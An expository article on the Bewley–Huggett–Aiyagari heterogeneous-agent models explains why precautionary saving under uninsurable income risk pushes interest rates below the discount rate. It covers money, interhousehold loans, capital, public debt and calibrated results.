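# Falling returns when many precautionary savers compete: the Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari models

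## Precautionary savers and the markets in which they meet

The Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari models are economic models of people whose incomes rise and fall by luck and who cannot insure against this, so saving is their only protection. Everyone saves for this reason, and their combined savings are large enough to affect the return that any of them can earn. The models are named after the economists Truman Bewley, Mark Huggett and S. Rao Aiyagari. In *One-Sided Limited Commitment and Aggregate Risk*, Ando, Krüger and Uhlig (2023) also count Ayşe Imrohoroğlu among the founders and call the framework the canonical macroeconomic model of households that differ from one another.

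The best-known result of these models is that the interest rate, r, settles below savers' discount rate, ρ. The interest rate is the yearly real return on saving after depreciation. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a saver marks down future well-being, so someone with a discount rate of 4% values well-being a year from now roughly 4% less than the same well-being today. Economists often express this impatience as a discount factor, β = 1/(1 + ρ), which is about 0.96 for this person.

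### One saver with an uncertain income

Suppose a person randomly earns either a high or a low income each period. Huggett (1990), in *The Risk-Free Rate in Heterogeneous-Agent, Incomplete-Insurance Economies*, set the high income at 1 and the low income at 0.1, with six periods to the year, and interpreted them as employment and unemployment. An employed person stays employed the next period with probability 0.925, and an unemployed person stays unemployed with probability 0.5, so unemployment lasts two periods on average, or about 17 weeks.

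The saver's budget constraint is

cₜ + aₜ₊₁ = yₜ + (1 + r)aₜ, with aₜ₊₁ ≥ −b.

The right side is everything the saver has in period t, which is this period's income, yₜ, plus the wealth brought in from the previous period, aₜ, with interest. The left side is its two uses, consumption now, cₜ, and wealth carried into the next period, aₜ₊₁. The saver may owe at most b, so the borrowing limit, the lowest wealth a saver may hold, is −b. This limit is often zero. Huggett tried several limits, from a debt of about four and a half months' average income to one of about a year and a half's. Even if lenders set no fixed limit, *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)* puts the most a saver could borrow at the lowest possible income divided by the interest rate, because a saver who owed more could not pay even the interest through a long run of bad luck.

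Economists call insurance incomplete when, as here, the only available asset pays the same whatever happens to its owner. The budget constraint therefore has no term for a payment that arrives only when income is low.

The saver chooses consumption to maximize expected well-being, the sum of u(cₜ) over all future periods, discounted by a factor of β per period. The usual choice is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where γ is risk aversion, or log c when γ = 1. Saving depends on marginal utility, u′(c) = c^(−γ), which is the value of a little more consumption to someone who already consumes c. It is higher for the poor than for the rich, and γ determines how steeply it falls as consumption rises.

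A saver who has chosen well satisfies the Euler equation:

u′(cₜ) = β(1 + r)·Eₜ[u′(cₜ₊₁)] + μₜ.

A saver who gives up one unit of consumption today loses u′(cₜ). Next period the saver has 1 + r extra units, each worth u′(cₜ₊₁). The saver discounts this gain by β and averages it over the possible incomes; Eₜ stands for that average, as seen from period t. The saver should save more if the gain is larger than the loss, and less if it is smaller. The last term, μₜ, is zero unless the saver is at the borrowing limit, where it is positive and measures how much the saver would still gain by moving consumption from tomorrow to today if someone would lend.

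With this utility function, uncertainty about income raises saving, as a two-period example shows. Suppose γ = 1, so that marginal utility is 1/c, and r and ρ are both zero. The saver earns 1 today and expects 1 tomorrow. If tomorrow's income is certain, consuming 1 in each period satisfies the Euler equation, and the saver saves nothing. Now suppose tomorrow's income is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Average income is unchanged, but without saving, marginal utility tomorrow would be 0.67 in the good case and 2 in the bad one, an average of 1.33, compared with 1 today. The saver therefore cuts consumption today until marginal utility today equals expected marginal utility tomorrow, which means saving about 11% of today's income. With γ = 3, the saver saves about 17%.

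This extra saving is called precautionary saving, and it comes from the shape of marginal utility. The curve 1/c is convex, meaning that it rises faster as consumption falls than it drops as consumption rises, so spreading consumption out around the same average raises average marginal utility. Economists call a saver with convex marginal utility prudent. Risk aversion only requires marginal utility to fall. A saver with quadratic utility, whose marginal utility falls in a straight line, dislikes gambles but would save nothing in the example above, because the good and bad cases cancel. Under quadratic utility, with r equal to ρ and no bar on negative consumption, people act on expected earnings alone and ignore how widely those earnings might vary, as Aiyagari explained in his essay "Macroeconomics With Frictions" (1994, published again in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly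 Review* in 1997). Every utility function of the form used in these models, with γ above zero, has convex marginal utility.

The borrowing limit gives a second reason to hold a reserve, and this one works even on the quadratic saver. Apply the Euler equation to next period's marginal utility and substitute it into this period's:

u′(cₜ) = [β(1 + r)]²·Eₜ[u′(cₜ₊₂)] + β(1 + r)·Eₜ[μₜ₊₁] + μₜ.

The middle term is positive if there is any chance of hitting the borrowing limit next period. It raises marginal utility today, which means lower consumption. *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)* points out that a saver who could borrow freely today therefore still saves in case they hit the limit next period.

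Impatience reduces saving. When r is below ρ, a saver with a safe income would gradually run wealth down to the borrowing limit, since the return does not make up for the wait. A saver with a risky income balances this impatience against the precautionary motive. Huggett proved that in his model, if r is below ρ and the high income is at least as likely after a high-income period as after a low-income one, people with the low income always draw on their wealth until they reach the borrowing limit, while people with the high income add to theirs only up to a certain level. Anyone who starts a period with few enough resources consumes as much as the borrowing limit allows. Above that point, each extra unit of resources raises consumption by less than one unit, and the rest is saved.

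### From one saver to a population

When a very large number of such savers have independent luck, their average income stays steady even though each person's income keeps changing by a factor of ten. With Huggett's probabilities, the number of people losing work in a period equals the number finding it when about 87% have the high income, and average income is then about 0.88 per head. In a town of 10,000, the average would still vary by about a third of a percent by chance. Huggett assumed a continuum of people, an idealised infinite population in which this variation disappears.

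The basic models leave out recessions because a recession hits many people together and does not average out. They keep only uninsured individual risk, which is independent across households and which this literature calls idiosyncratic risk. This risk is large. In an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Aiyagari put typical swings in consumption per head at under 1% around trend and in income per head at under 2%, compared with as much as 25% for one person's earnings.

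With totals steady, prices can be steady too, so the economy can be in a stationary equilibrium, in which prices and the distribution of wealth stay constant while individuals move within that distribution. Huggett defines this equilibrium by three conditions. Everyone chooses as well as possible at the going interest rate. The asset market clears, so that what people wish to hold equals what there is to hold. And the distribution of wealth reproduces itself, so that the share of people with wealth below any given level is the same next period as this period. The people who make up that share partly change, as some lose work and draw down their wealth while others find work and build theirs up.

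Each saver takes the interest rate as given, because one person among millions cannot shift it, but together the savers set it. Desired total wealth, A(r), is the average wealth that people end up holding if the interest rate stays at r forever. At any moment some people are spending their reserves and others are rebuilding them, so individual luck averages out. Income risk still raises A(r), because all of them want more wealth than they would if their incomes were safe. The equilibrium interest rate is the one at which A(r) equals the assets in existence. In Huggett's economy those assets are loans between savers, which sum to zero, and in Aiyagari's they are the machines and buildings that firms use.

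### What full insurance would give

The natural comparison is with an economy in which people can insure fully. Imrohoroğlu built one as a benchmark, in which everybody receives the average income whether or not they have work. If total income is constant, each person's consumption is constant too, so marginal utility is the same on both sides of the Euler equation and cancels, leaving 1 = β(1 + r), or r = ρ.

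With full insurance and no growth, the interest rate must equal the rate of time preference, ρ. At a higher rate everybody would want to postpone consumption, and at a lower rate everybody would want to bring it forward, but the whole population cannot do either forever in an economy without growth. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, the condition becomes 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ, because people who expect to be richer need a higher return before they will wait. In Huggett's calibration, which has no growth, the full-insurance interest rate is about 4% a year, and the rate falls below that only because of missing insurance and limited borrowing.

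Households are not fully insured. Full insurance would make each person's consumption move in step with everyone else's, whatever happened to that person's pay, and Aiyagari's essay reports a wealth of evidence against this. Insurers also have good reasons to stay out of the market. If nobody else can verify a person's income, a policy against low income invites false claims. The models rule out insurance contracts by assumption instead of deriving their absence from such reasons, and Ando and colleagues object that people in the models would gladly sign them. They also cite evidence that real households cope with lasting changes in income better than the standard model can easily explain. In their own model, people can buy insurance against every outcome but cannot promise to pay later, because they could walk away from the debt, and they are still not fully insured. Assuming that some insurance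 is missing therefore looks well founded, but allowing households nothing except a savings account probably overstates how exposed they are.

### Four questions and one kind of saver

The founding papers began with separate questions, and none set out to find a general limit on accumulation. Bewley's papers, listed in the profile *Truman F. Bewley, 1941-*, began in 1977 with a theoretical treatment of Milton Friedman's permanent income hypothesis, the idea that people consume according to their long-run income and use savings to absorb the rest. By 1980 he had turned to money, asking how fast its quantity should grow or shrink when people hold cash as their reserve. The standard answer is that it should shrink, and Kehoe, Levine and Woodford (1990), in *The Optimum Quantity of Money Revisited*, name Bewley among the economists who gave it. Imrohoroğlu (1989), in *Cost of Business Cycles with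 Indivisibilities and Liquidity Constraints*, asked how much recessions hurt. Robert Lucas had put the loss at 0.1% of American consumption, assuming that people insure one another perfectly. She recomputed it for people who have only their savings, with the real return on those savings fixed at zero. Huggett (1993), in the published version of his paper, asked why safe assets had paid an average real return of less than 1% when standard models predicted more. Aiyagari (1994), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, put the same kind of saver into the standard growth model, with firms and capital, and asked how much precaution adds to a nation's saving and how unequal wealth becomes compared with income.

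In her summary of Bewley's 1980 paper, Imrohoroğlu notes that self-insurance is costless when the interest rate equals the discount rate, because the interest exactly compensates the saver for waiting. But a prudent person who can enlarge a reserve at no cost has no obvious reason to stop, since a longer run of bad luck is always possible. At this full-insurance interest rate, everyone would be in that position at once. Nobody in these economies aims for a particular level of total savings, and no rule caps it, yet there is only so much capital to own and only so much that borrowers may owe. All of these models therefore have to explain what stops total savings from growing.

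## How the market pushes the interest rate below the discount rate

A fall in the interest rate stops total savings from growing. If r equaled ρ, savers would together want more wealth than any economy contains. They would bid up the prices of existing assets, and a higher price for the same future payment means a lower return. A claim to 1 unit of consumption next year yields 4.17% if it costs 0.96, and 3.1% if it costs 0.97.

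### Why no reserve is large enough at r = ρ

Angeletos, in the lecture notes *Self Insurance and Risk Taking* (2004), proves that when r = ρ, desired wealth has no limit for a saver whose income is independent from one period to the next. At this rate β(1 + r) equals 1, so the Euler equation implies that marginal utility today is at least as high as average marginal utility tomorrow. Suppose the saver's wealth had a ceiling that good luck could bring it up to but never past. A saver at the ceiling would have as much to spend as they ever could, so their marginal utility would be at its lowest. Next period, good luck would leave them at the ceiling, and any worse luck would raise their marginal utility. Average marginal utility tomorrow would then be higher than marginal utility today, which contradicts the Euler equation. The saver would do better by saving a little more, so their wealth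 could rise past the supposed ceiling.

A second argument shows that wealth really does grow past every level and does not merely have a small chance of doing so. Define

Mₜ = [β(1 + r)]ᵗ·u′(cₜ).

This quantity is never negative, and by the Euler equation nobody can ever expect it to rise. Mathematicians call such a quantity a non-negative supermartingale, and a standard theorem guarantees that it settles down to a finite value in the long run. What this means for the saver depends on the interest rate:

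- If r is above ρ, the factor in brackets grows without limit, so Mₜ can settle only if marginal utility falls to zero. Consumption and wealth must grow without limit.
- If r equals ρ, the factor is always 1, so marginal utility itself has to settle. It cannot settle at a positive level, because new income shocks would keep disturbing it. It therefore falls to zero, and wealth again grows without limit, though with many setbacks on the way.
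- If r is below ρ, the factor shrinks to zero, and Mₜ settles even if consumption just goes on fluctuating. Wealth can stay finite.

Desired wealth also becomes very large before r reaches ρ. Angeletos derives a rough formula in which it is proportional to 1/√(ρ − r), so savers want ten times as much wealth when the gap between the two rates shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The formula, which he describes as a heuristic version of the exact analysis in Aiyagari's 1994 paper, is best read as a guide to the shape of the curve.

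Suppose the economy contains a finite amount of assets. At a rate just below ρ, savers want to hold more than that amount. At a low enough rate they want less, because impatience outweighs precaution and most of them stay near the borrowing limit. If desired wealth varies continuously with the rate, it equals the supply of assets at some rate below ρ. No rate at or above ρ could balance the market, because desired wealth has no finite value there. This argument works for any kind of asset whose total value is finite at r = ρ, but the kind of asset affects what else changes as the rate falls.

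### Money in a fixed quantity

In Bewley's economy the only asset is money, and the government fixes its quantity. If money earns no interest and prices are steady, its real return is zero. This is below ρ, so average desired wealth, A(0), is finite. Let M be the quantity of money per head and p the price level, so that people hold real balances of M/p on average. If they want to hold more than this, they try to sell more goods than they buy. They cannot all succeed, since every purchase is someone else's sale, so prices fall. This raises the real value of the existing money until M/p equals A(0).

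Milton Friedman argued that money should earn a return, partly so that people could insure themselves by holding it. The government could provide this return by paying interest on money balances and funding it with an equal tax on everyone. According to Green and Zhou, in *Money as a Mechanism in a Bewley Economy* (2004), Bewley conjectured in 1980 that people would come close to full insurance if the government paid a rate just below ρ. But Bewley (1983), in *A Difficulty with the Optimum Quantity of Money*, showed that with finitely many immortal consumers, an equilibrium exists if the interest rate is low enough, and may not exist if the rate is too close to some consumer's discount rate.

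At r = ρ itself, the failure follows from the argument above. Everyone would want unlimited real balances, and no positive price level could make a fixed quantity of money worth that much. Rates slightly below ρ can fail as well, and in a large population the tax explains why. Write m̄ for average real balances. Interest then costs the government r·m̄ per head, and each person pays that amount in tax. A saver who holds real balances mₜ has the budget

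cₜ + mₜ₊₁ = yₜ − r·m̄ + (1 + r)mₜ, with mₜ₊₁ ≥ 0.

Let aₜ = mₜ − m̄, the saver's balance relative to the average. Substituting this in, the tax cancels against the interest on average balances, which leaves

cₜ + aₜ₊₁ = yₜ + (1 + r)aₜ, with aₜ₊₁ ≥ −m̄.

This is the budget of someone who can borrow up to m̄ in an economy where wealth averages zero. A person with no money still owes the tax every period, which equals the interest on a debt of m̄.

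The tax that pays the interest, r·m̄ per person, cannot exceed the lowest possible income, just as a borrower can owe at most that income divided by r. As the government raises r towards ρ, people want larger balances, and the tax grows until people with the lowest income cannot afford it. With Huggett's numbers, the lowest income is 0.1 per two-month period, so at 4% a year the tax could support average balances of about 15 units, a little under three years' average income. If the lowest income were zero, the government could not collect the tax from everyone, and so could not pay interest this way.

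This constraint is weaker when consumers are patient. Green and Zhou report that Bewley also showed that the government can bring the interest rate arbitrarily close to ρ as consumers become more patient. Very patient consumers have a ρ close to zero, so the interest rate is also close to zero, and a small tax supports very large balances.

A central bank that fixes the nominal interest rate cannot keep the real rate at ρ either. Geanakoplos, Karatzas and colleagues (2014), in *Inflationary equilibrium in a stochastic economy with independent agents*, study a Bewley economy whose central bank borrows and lends at a fixed nominal rate. They find that inflation is higher when individual incomes are uncertain. With the nominal rate fixed, higher inflation means a lower real return, so precautionary saving still lowers r.

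### Loans between savers

Consumption goods in Huggett's economy are perishable, so people can save only by lending to one another, and the market clears only if A(r) = 0. The borrowing limit therefore restricts savers as well as borrowers, because savers can lend only as much as others are allowed to owe.

Huggett attributes the low interest rate to this restriction. A low rate discourages people from building up large credit balances, which would otherwise supply more loans than borrowers could take up. It also makes debt cheaper for those who still have room to borrow.

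The equilibrium has no simple formula, so economists find it by trial and error on a computer, following steps set out in Edmond's *Introduction to incomplete markets*. They guess the price of a claim to one unit next period and work out what each saver would do at that price for every combination of wealth and income. They then follow the population until the distribution of wealth stops changing, and add up everyone's holdings. If the total is positive, people want to lend more than others want to borrow, so the next guess is a higher price, which means a lower interest rate. If the total is negative, the next guess is a lower price. The search ends when the total is close to zero.

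With savers' discount rate at about 4.2% a year, Huggett's published results were these:

| Most a person may owe | About | Yearly interest rate | Price of 1 unit next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4½ months' average income | −7.1% | 1.0124 |
| 4 | 9 months' | 2.3% | 0.9962 |
| 6 | 14 months' | 3.4% | 0.9944 |
| 8 | 18 months' | 4.0% | 0.9935 |

In the first row, people pay more than one unit now for one unit two months later because they have no better way to prepare for unemployment. As the borrowing limit loosens, more lending is possible, and people need smaller reserves because they can also borrow when they have bad luck. Both changes raise the rate towards ρ. In his 1990 working paper, Huggett reported somewhat lower rates for the last three rows, such as 3.5% for the last, and warned that the size of the computing error was unknown. The small gap in the last row is therefore less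 certain than the very large gap in the first. He also found lower rates at every limit when he raised risk aversion from 1.5 to 3.

Money would help the people in the first row. At r = 0 there is no interest to pay and so no tax. Money worth m̄ per head then has the same effect as raising the borrowing limit from 2 to 2 + m̄, by the algebra of the previous section. A limit of 4 gives a positive rate, so money worth less than 2 units per head, or under five months' average income, would lift the interest rate from −7.1% to zero, though not to ρ.

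### A case simple enough to solve by hand

In *Caballero Meets Bewley* (2003), Wang keeps Huggett's market for loans but changes the utility function so that the equilibrium reduces to one equation. His savers have exponential utility, u(c) = −e^(−θc)/θ, where θ measures their dislike of a gamble of a given size. Unlike the savers in the other models, they dislike that gamble equally whether they are rich or poor, and they may consume negative amounts.

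Suppose that each year's income shock is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction φ of any deviation from average income carries over to the next year. Someone with a lucky year raises consumption by the interest on the whole value of that luck, including the higher income it brings later. This makes the standard deviation of next year's consumption

s = σr/(1 + r − φ).

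For exponential utility and normal shocks, the Euler equation then gives the expected change in consumption from one year to the next:

Eₜ[cₜ₊₁] − cₜ = θs²/2 − (1/θ)·ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)].

The first term on the right comes from precaution. A saver who faces risk consumes less today, so consumption tends to rise later. The second comes from impatience and works the other way whenever r is below ρ. Both terms are the same for every saver. But total income is constant and nobody can store goods, so average consumption cannot rise or fall, and the two terms must cancel:

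θ²s²/2 = ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)].

At r = ρ, the right side is zero and the left side is positive, so everyone would be saving on balance and nobody would be borrowing what they save. As r approaches zero, the left side also approaches zero, because a saver who earns almost no interest spreads each shock over so much of the future that this year's consumption hardly changes. The right side is still positive there, so the two sides must be equal at some interest rate between zero and ρ.

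Suppose average income is 1, θ = 3, σ = 0.2 and the discount rate ρ is 4.17%. If shocks last only one year, the equilibrium interest rate is 4.14%, a few hundredths of a percentage point below the discount rate. If nine-tenths of each shock carries over to the next year, the interest rate is about 3.1%, roughly a percentage point below the discount rate. Persistent shocks lower the interest rate more because a lasting fall in income forces a saver to cut consumption by much more than a single bad year does, which a modest reserve can cover.

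In this equilibrium, each person consumes exactly as Friedman's permanent income hypothesis prescribes. People still have a precautionary motive to save, but at the market interest rate their impatience offsets it. Each saver's wealth then drifts up and down with no level to return to, so the distribution of wealth keeps spreading out although its average stays at zero, and the economy lacks the steady distribution that Huggett required. Wang suggests giving people a constant chance of dying as one way to restore it. The utility function that Huggett and Aiyagari use makes this unnecessary. Rich people in those models live mostly on their wealth and have little to fear from a low income, so their precautionary motive fades, impatience outweighs it, and their wealth comes back down.

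### Capital whose return falls

Aiyagari lets savers own the machines and buildings that firms use. When people save more, the economy now has something to show for it, because the extra saving becomes extra capital. Each worker with k units of capital produces k^α, where α is the capital share, the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Firms rent capital until the last unit adds just as much to output as it costs them:

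αk^(α−1) = r + δ.

The right side is the rental rate, which covers the owner's return, r, and depreciation, δ, the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Since α is less than 1, each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so the rental rate falls as capital accumulates. At r = ρ, firms therefore want a finite amount of capital, but savers want unlimited wealth. The two amounts are equal at a lower interest rate.

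With β = 0.96, α = 0.36 and δ = 0.08, the discount rate ρ is 1/0.96 − 1 = 4.17%. Under full insurance, r equals ρ, so the rental rate r + δ is 12.17%, capital is 5.45 units per worker and output is 1.84. If precautionary saving lowers r to 3%, the rental rate falls to 11%, capital rises to 6.38 and output rises to 1.95. Capital is then 17% larger than under full insurance, but output is only about 6% larger. The extra 0.93 units of capital, equal to about half a year's output, are enough to lower the return by 1.17 percentage points.

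The saving rate follows from the same condition. Capital's share of output is (r + δ)k = αk^α, so the ratio of capital to output is α/(r + δ). In a stationary equilibrium, saving only replaces what wears out, so the saving rate is δ times this ratio:

saving rate = αδ/(r + δ).

The aggregate saving rate is 23.7% at r = 4.17% and 26.2% at r = 3%. Aiyagari estimated that precautionary saving adds less than 3 percentage points to this rate in plausible cases.

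The extra capital also makes workers more productive, which raises their wages. Income shocks in this model change how much labour a person can supply, so higher wages make each shock larger in units of output, and people want larger reserves. With the usual utility function and no borrowing, desired wealth at a given interest rate rises in proportion to the wage. In the example, however, the wage rises by only 6% while capital rises by 17%. Reserves that grew in line with wages would absorb only about a third of the new capital, and people will hold the rest only if they want more wealth relative to their wages than before. They do want more as a precaution against income shocks, but the fall in r limits how much more.

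Huggett's economy has no capital to absorb extra saving. Average wealth there is zero at every interest rate, so only r and the amount people borrow from one another can adjust. In an economy with capital, part of the adjustment is investment in new machines.

### Government debt as a further asset

A government that borrows gives savers something else to hold. If it owes D per worker, the market clears when

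A(r) = K(r) + D,

where K(r) is the capital that firms want at that rate. More debt means that savers hold more assets in total, and they will do so only at a higher interest rate. At a higher rate, firms want less capital.

If the government in the example borrows enough to raise r from 3% to 3.5%, capital falls from 6.38 to 5.95 units per worker. If savers want more total wealth at the higher rate, the debt must be larger than the 0.43 drop in capital, so a unit of debt displaces less than a unit of capital. r stays below ρ however much the government borrows, because no finite debt could satisfy savers if r equaled ρ.

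In *The Optimum Quantity of Debt* (1997), Aiyagari and McGrattan weigh the gains from public debt against its costs. Debt gives households another asset with which to smooth their consumption, and it effectively loosens their borrowing limits. By the same algebra as for money, a debt of D per head has the same effect as letting each person borrow D more, if everyone pays an equal share of the interest. An earlier version, *The Optimal Quantity of Debt*, adds that a higher interest rate makes a reserve less costly to hold and more effective at smoothing consumption.

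The loosening matters only if lenders were limiting people to less than they could repay. If savers could already borrow the most they could ever repay, they would gain nothing, because the new tax reduces that maximum by exactly D. The debt would then leave the interest rate and the capital stock unchanged.

Aiyagari and McGrattan count two costs of government debt. The taxes it requires weaken incentives and worsen the distribution of wealth, and the debt reduces the capital stock, which lowers consumption per head. They conclude that moving American debt from its level at the time to the best level would bring a small gain.

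Their savers choose between bonds and safe capital. The case for debt is stronger when people can also make risky investments in their own future income. Bayer and Stohler (2025), in *Can Public Debt Crowd in Private Investment?*, model households that invest to reach a risky high-income state. Public debt gives these households a cushion that encourages them to take the risk, so moderate debt increases investment and growth. When debt is too high, the loss of capital and the cost of taxes outweigh this benefit. Debt still absorbs savings in their model, but its effect on investment depends on what people would otherwise have done with the money.

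### Resources and their market value

A lower interest rate can make savers wealthier without adding any resources to the economy. Consider a plot of land that pays 1 a year for ever. At an interest rate of r it is worth 1/r, the sum that would earn interest of 1 a year, so it is worth 20 at 5% and 40 at 2.5%. If precautionary saving lowers the rate from 5% to 2.5%, the owner's wealth doubles, but the land still pays 1 a year. A saver who wants wealth of 40 then needs one plot instead of two, and receives half as much income.

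This revaluation also helps meet savers' demand for reserves. If land were the only asset, each plot would have a finite value of 24 at r = ρ = 4.17%, so the interest rate would have to fall below ρ. As the rate fell, the land would gain value and meet more of the demand. Its value would grow without limit as r approached zero, so the market would clear while r was still positive. An asset that pays a fixed amount for ever thus prevents the negative interest rates that Huggett found in his economy of loans.

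The models differ in whether saving can increase total resources. It cannot in Bewley's or Huggett's economy, where incomes are given. Bewley's money gains real value when prices fall, but its holders as a group have no more goods. In Huggett's economy, households' combined net wealth is zero at any interest rate. In Aiyagari's economy, saving can increase total resources because people can turn a unit of output into a unit of capital. A machine therefore never costs more than the output needed to make it, and total wealth equals the physical capital stock. Of the founding models, only Aiyagari's can be used to study how much physical capital savers will build up.

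### The most capital that output can maintain

Production puts its own upper limit on capital, whatever savers want. Each year, δk units of capital wear out per worker, and the economy has to replace them from its output, k^α. Consumption is what remains:

c = k^α − δk.

Capital can stay at a given level only if this is not negative, so the largest level that output can maintain is the one at which k^α = δk. Dividing both sides by δk^α gives k^(1−α) = 1/δ, and therefore

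k_max = (1/δ)^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.36 and δ = 0.08, this is 12.5^1.5625, or about 51.8 units per worker. That is about 9.5 times the full-insurance level.

| Interest rate | Capital per worker | Output | Share of output saved | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.17% (full insurance) | 5.45 | 1.84 | 23.7% | 1.41 |
| 3% | 6.38 | 1.95 | 26.2% | 1.44 |
| 0% | 10.49 | 2.33 | 36% | 1.49 |
| −5.12% (largest sustainable stock) | 51.75 | 4.14 | 100% | 0 |

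Consumption rises with capital until the interest rate reaches zero. Beyond that point consumption falls, because an extra machine produces less than it takes to maintain it. In the last row, which has the largest capital stock, all output goes into replacing worn-out machines and consumption is zero. The rental rate is αk^(α−1), and k^(α−1) equals δ at this stock, so the rental rate is αδ, or 2.88%. That covers just over a third of the 8% of capital that wears out each year, so the owners lose 5.12% of their capital annually.

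Savers would never choose this outcome, since it would leave them nothing to consume, but capital could not grow past this maximum even if people cared only about owning more of it. An economy that started from the full-insurance level and invested all of its output would need roughly half a century to come within a tenth of the maximum. The maximum exists because output per unit of capital keeps falling until it equals δ, which need not happen if capital can replace labour well enough. Precautionary savers stop far short of the maximum. At an interest rate of 3%, they have raised capital about 2% of the way to it from the full-insurance level.

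## How much extra capital the models predict, and whether it is too much

Huggett and Aiyagari both based their income risks on American data, but their results differ greatly in size. The interest rate can fall more than ten percentage points below the discount rate in Huggett's economy, where loans between households are the only asset, but it falls less than one and a half points below it in Aiyagari's economy with moderate risks.

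### Huggett's interest rates

Huggett chose the chances of losing and finding work so that the standard deviation of a person's yearly earnings is 20% of the average. He used data on American men of prime working age in the 1970s, whose yearly hours varied by 16% to 32%, depending on their education. Men's spells of unemployment lasted 12.3 weeks on average between 1948 and 1988, but he set the average at 17 weeks because many spells end when people stop looking for work. He took his main value for risk aversion, 1.5, from studies of individual behaviour.

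His 1990 working paper gives these yearly interest rates, which for risk aversion of 1.5 are somewhat lower than the published ones:

| Most a person may owe | Risk aversion 1.5 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months' average income | −7.4% | −23% |
| 9 months' | 1.2% | −4.5% |
| 14 months' | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 18 months' | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Doubling risk aversion lowers the interest rate by about one percentage point when people can borrow a lot, and by almost 16 percentage points when they can borrow little.

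Huggett wanted to explain a return of less than 1%. The model can match it with a borrowing limit of 14 months' income if risk aversion is 3, but the limit has to be below 9 months' income if risk aversion is 1.5. The model can also match many other rates with other limits, and it gives no basis for choosing among them. Huggett noted that not every feasible limit makes the rate dramatically lower, and he wished for a theory of what determines the limits.

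### Aiyagari's saving rates

Aiyagari solved his model for risk aversion of 1, 3 and 5, for earnings with a standard deviation of 20% or 40% of their average, and for persistence of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Persistence is the fraction of this year's good or bad luck that carries over to the next. He used surveys of American workers to help choose these values.

When earnings are both highly variable and highly persistent, precautionary saving adds 7 to 14 percentage points to the saving rate, compared with less than 3 in moderate cases. By the formulas in the previous section, 3 extra points make capital about 20% larger than under full insurance, raise output by 7%, and lower the interest rate from 4.17% to 2.8%. With 7 extra points, capital is about 50% larger and the interest rate is a little over 1%. With 14, capital roughly doubles, output rises by about 30%, and the interest rate falls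 slightly below zero.

A typical case gives much less than 3 points. In *Constrained Efficiency in the Neoclassical Growth Model with Uninsurable Idiosyncratic Shocks*, Dávila, Hong and colleagues (2012) recomputed Aiyagari's model with a standard deviation of 20%, persistence of 0.6 and risk aversion of 2. Capital was 2% larger and output 0.7% larger than under full insurance, and the interest rate was 4.01%.

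The effect is smaller than in Huggett's economy because Aiyagari's savers have far more wealth to draw on. Even under full insurance, firms in Aiyagari's economy would use capital worth about three years' output, all owned by households. Huggett's savers can only lend to and borrow from one another.

### Why persistence matters so much

Aiyagari held the spread of earnings fixed when he raised their persistence. Higher persistence therefore keeps unlucky people unlucky for longer without changing the gap between lucky and unlucky people in any one year.

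Persistence makes a large difference to the reserve someone needs. If the standard deviation of yearly earnings is 20% and each year's luck is independent, good and bad years mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of total earnings over ten years is 0.63 years' pay. It rises to 1.14 years' pay with persistence of 0.6, and to 1.71 with persistence of 0.9. If the yearly standard deviation is 40% and persistence is 0.9, it is 3.4 years' pay. Average wealth in the full-insurance example is about 4.6 years' pay, so one bad decade could use up most of an average household's wealth, and many households own less than the average.

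The predicted extra capital is even larger in an economy with realistic inequality. Dávila and colleagues modelled one in which half the population earns 1 unit, another 44% earns 5.29, and the top 6% earns 46.55. People at the bottom have a 99.2% chance of staying there each year. People at the top have an 8.3% chance of falling to the middle level, which would cost them almost nine-tenths of their pay, so they save heavily. The richest 5% of households hold 53% of all wealth, compared with 58% in the United States. Capital is 2.3 times its full-insurance level, and output is 35% higher.

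This unequal economy and Aiyagari's both have interest rates of about 4% and capital worth about three years' output, but the discount rate is 12.7% in the unequal economy and 4.17% in Aiyagari's. Savers in the unequal economy face such large risks that they must be very impatient, or they would push the interest rate well below 4%. A country's accounts don't record the discount rate, so economists cannot tell from its capital stock and interest rate alone how much of its capital is precautionary, and their answer depends on what they assume about earnings.

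### When people choose how much to work

The models so far fix how many hours people work. Marcet, Obiols-Homs and Weil (2007), in *Incomplete markets, labor supply and capital accumulation*, let people choose their hours and found an effect that lowers capital. Under full insurance, people with jobs pay premiums that support people without them. Without insurance, workers keep that money, so they are richer and choose to work less. Marcet and colleagues prove this for a one-period economy.

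In their longer model, firms need fewer machines when people work fewer hours. Capital per hour worked is still higher than under full insurance, because the interest rate is below the discount rate. But total capital can be lower if hours fall far enough.

Letting people choose their hours also changes the argument for r < ρ. Someone who becomes rich enough stops working and no longer needs to save against uncertain pay. Desired wealth therefore has a limit even when r equals ρ. But at that rate everyone would eventually reach the limit and stop working. Capital earns almost nothing without workers, so the interest rate could not stay at ρ.

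Marcet and colleagues then solved the model on a computer. When utility is logarithmic in both consumption and leisure, lack of insurance raises capital only from 3.79 to 3.80. In other cases it lowers capital. With risk aversion of 2 over consumption, capital falls from 6.13 under full insurance to 4.03 without it. With risk aversion of 5 and a utility function under which hours respond more strongly, capital falls from 9.74 to 5.20, and output falls by more than half.

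These large falls do not fit the model's own rule for choosing hours. Workers should work until the value of a little more pay equals the value of the leisure they give up:

w·c^(−γ) = 2·l^(−η),

where w is the wage, l is leisure as a share of a person's time, and η determines how quickly extra leisure loses value. In the last case γ is 5 and η is 0.5. The published totals imply a wage of about 0.87, average consumption of 0.31, and average leisure for workers of 0.66. The left side is then about 300 and the right side about 2.5. People that poor would spend nearly all their time working, and differences among workers are not enough to explain the gap. The full-insurance results satisfy the rule, and so does the logarithmic case without insurance. The large falls in capital therefore probably come from an error in the calculation. The effect on hours is real in the one-period proof, but its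 size in a full economy remains open. Marcet and colleagues also left open whether it matters in practice.

### What one saver does to everyone else

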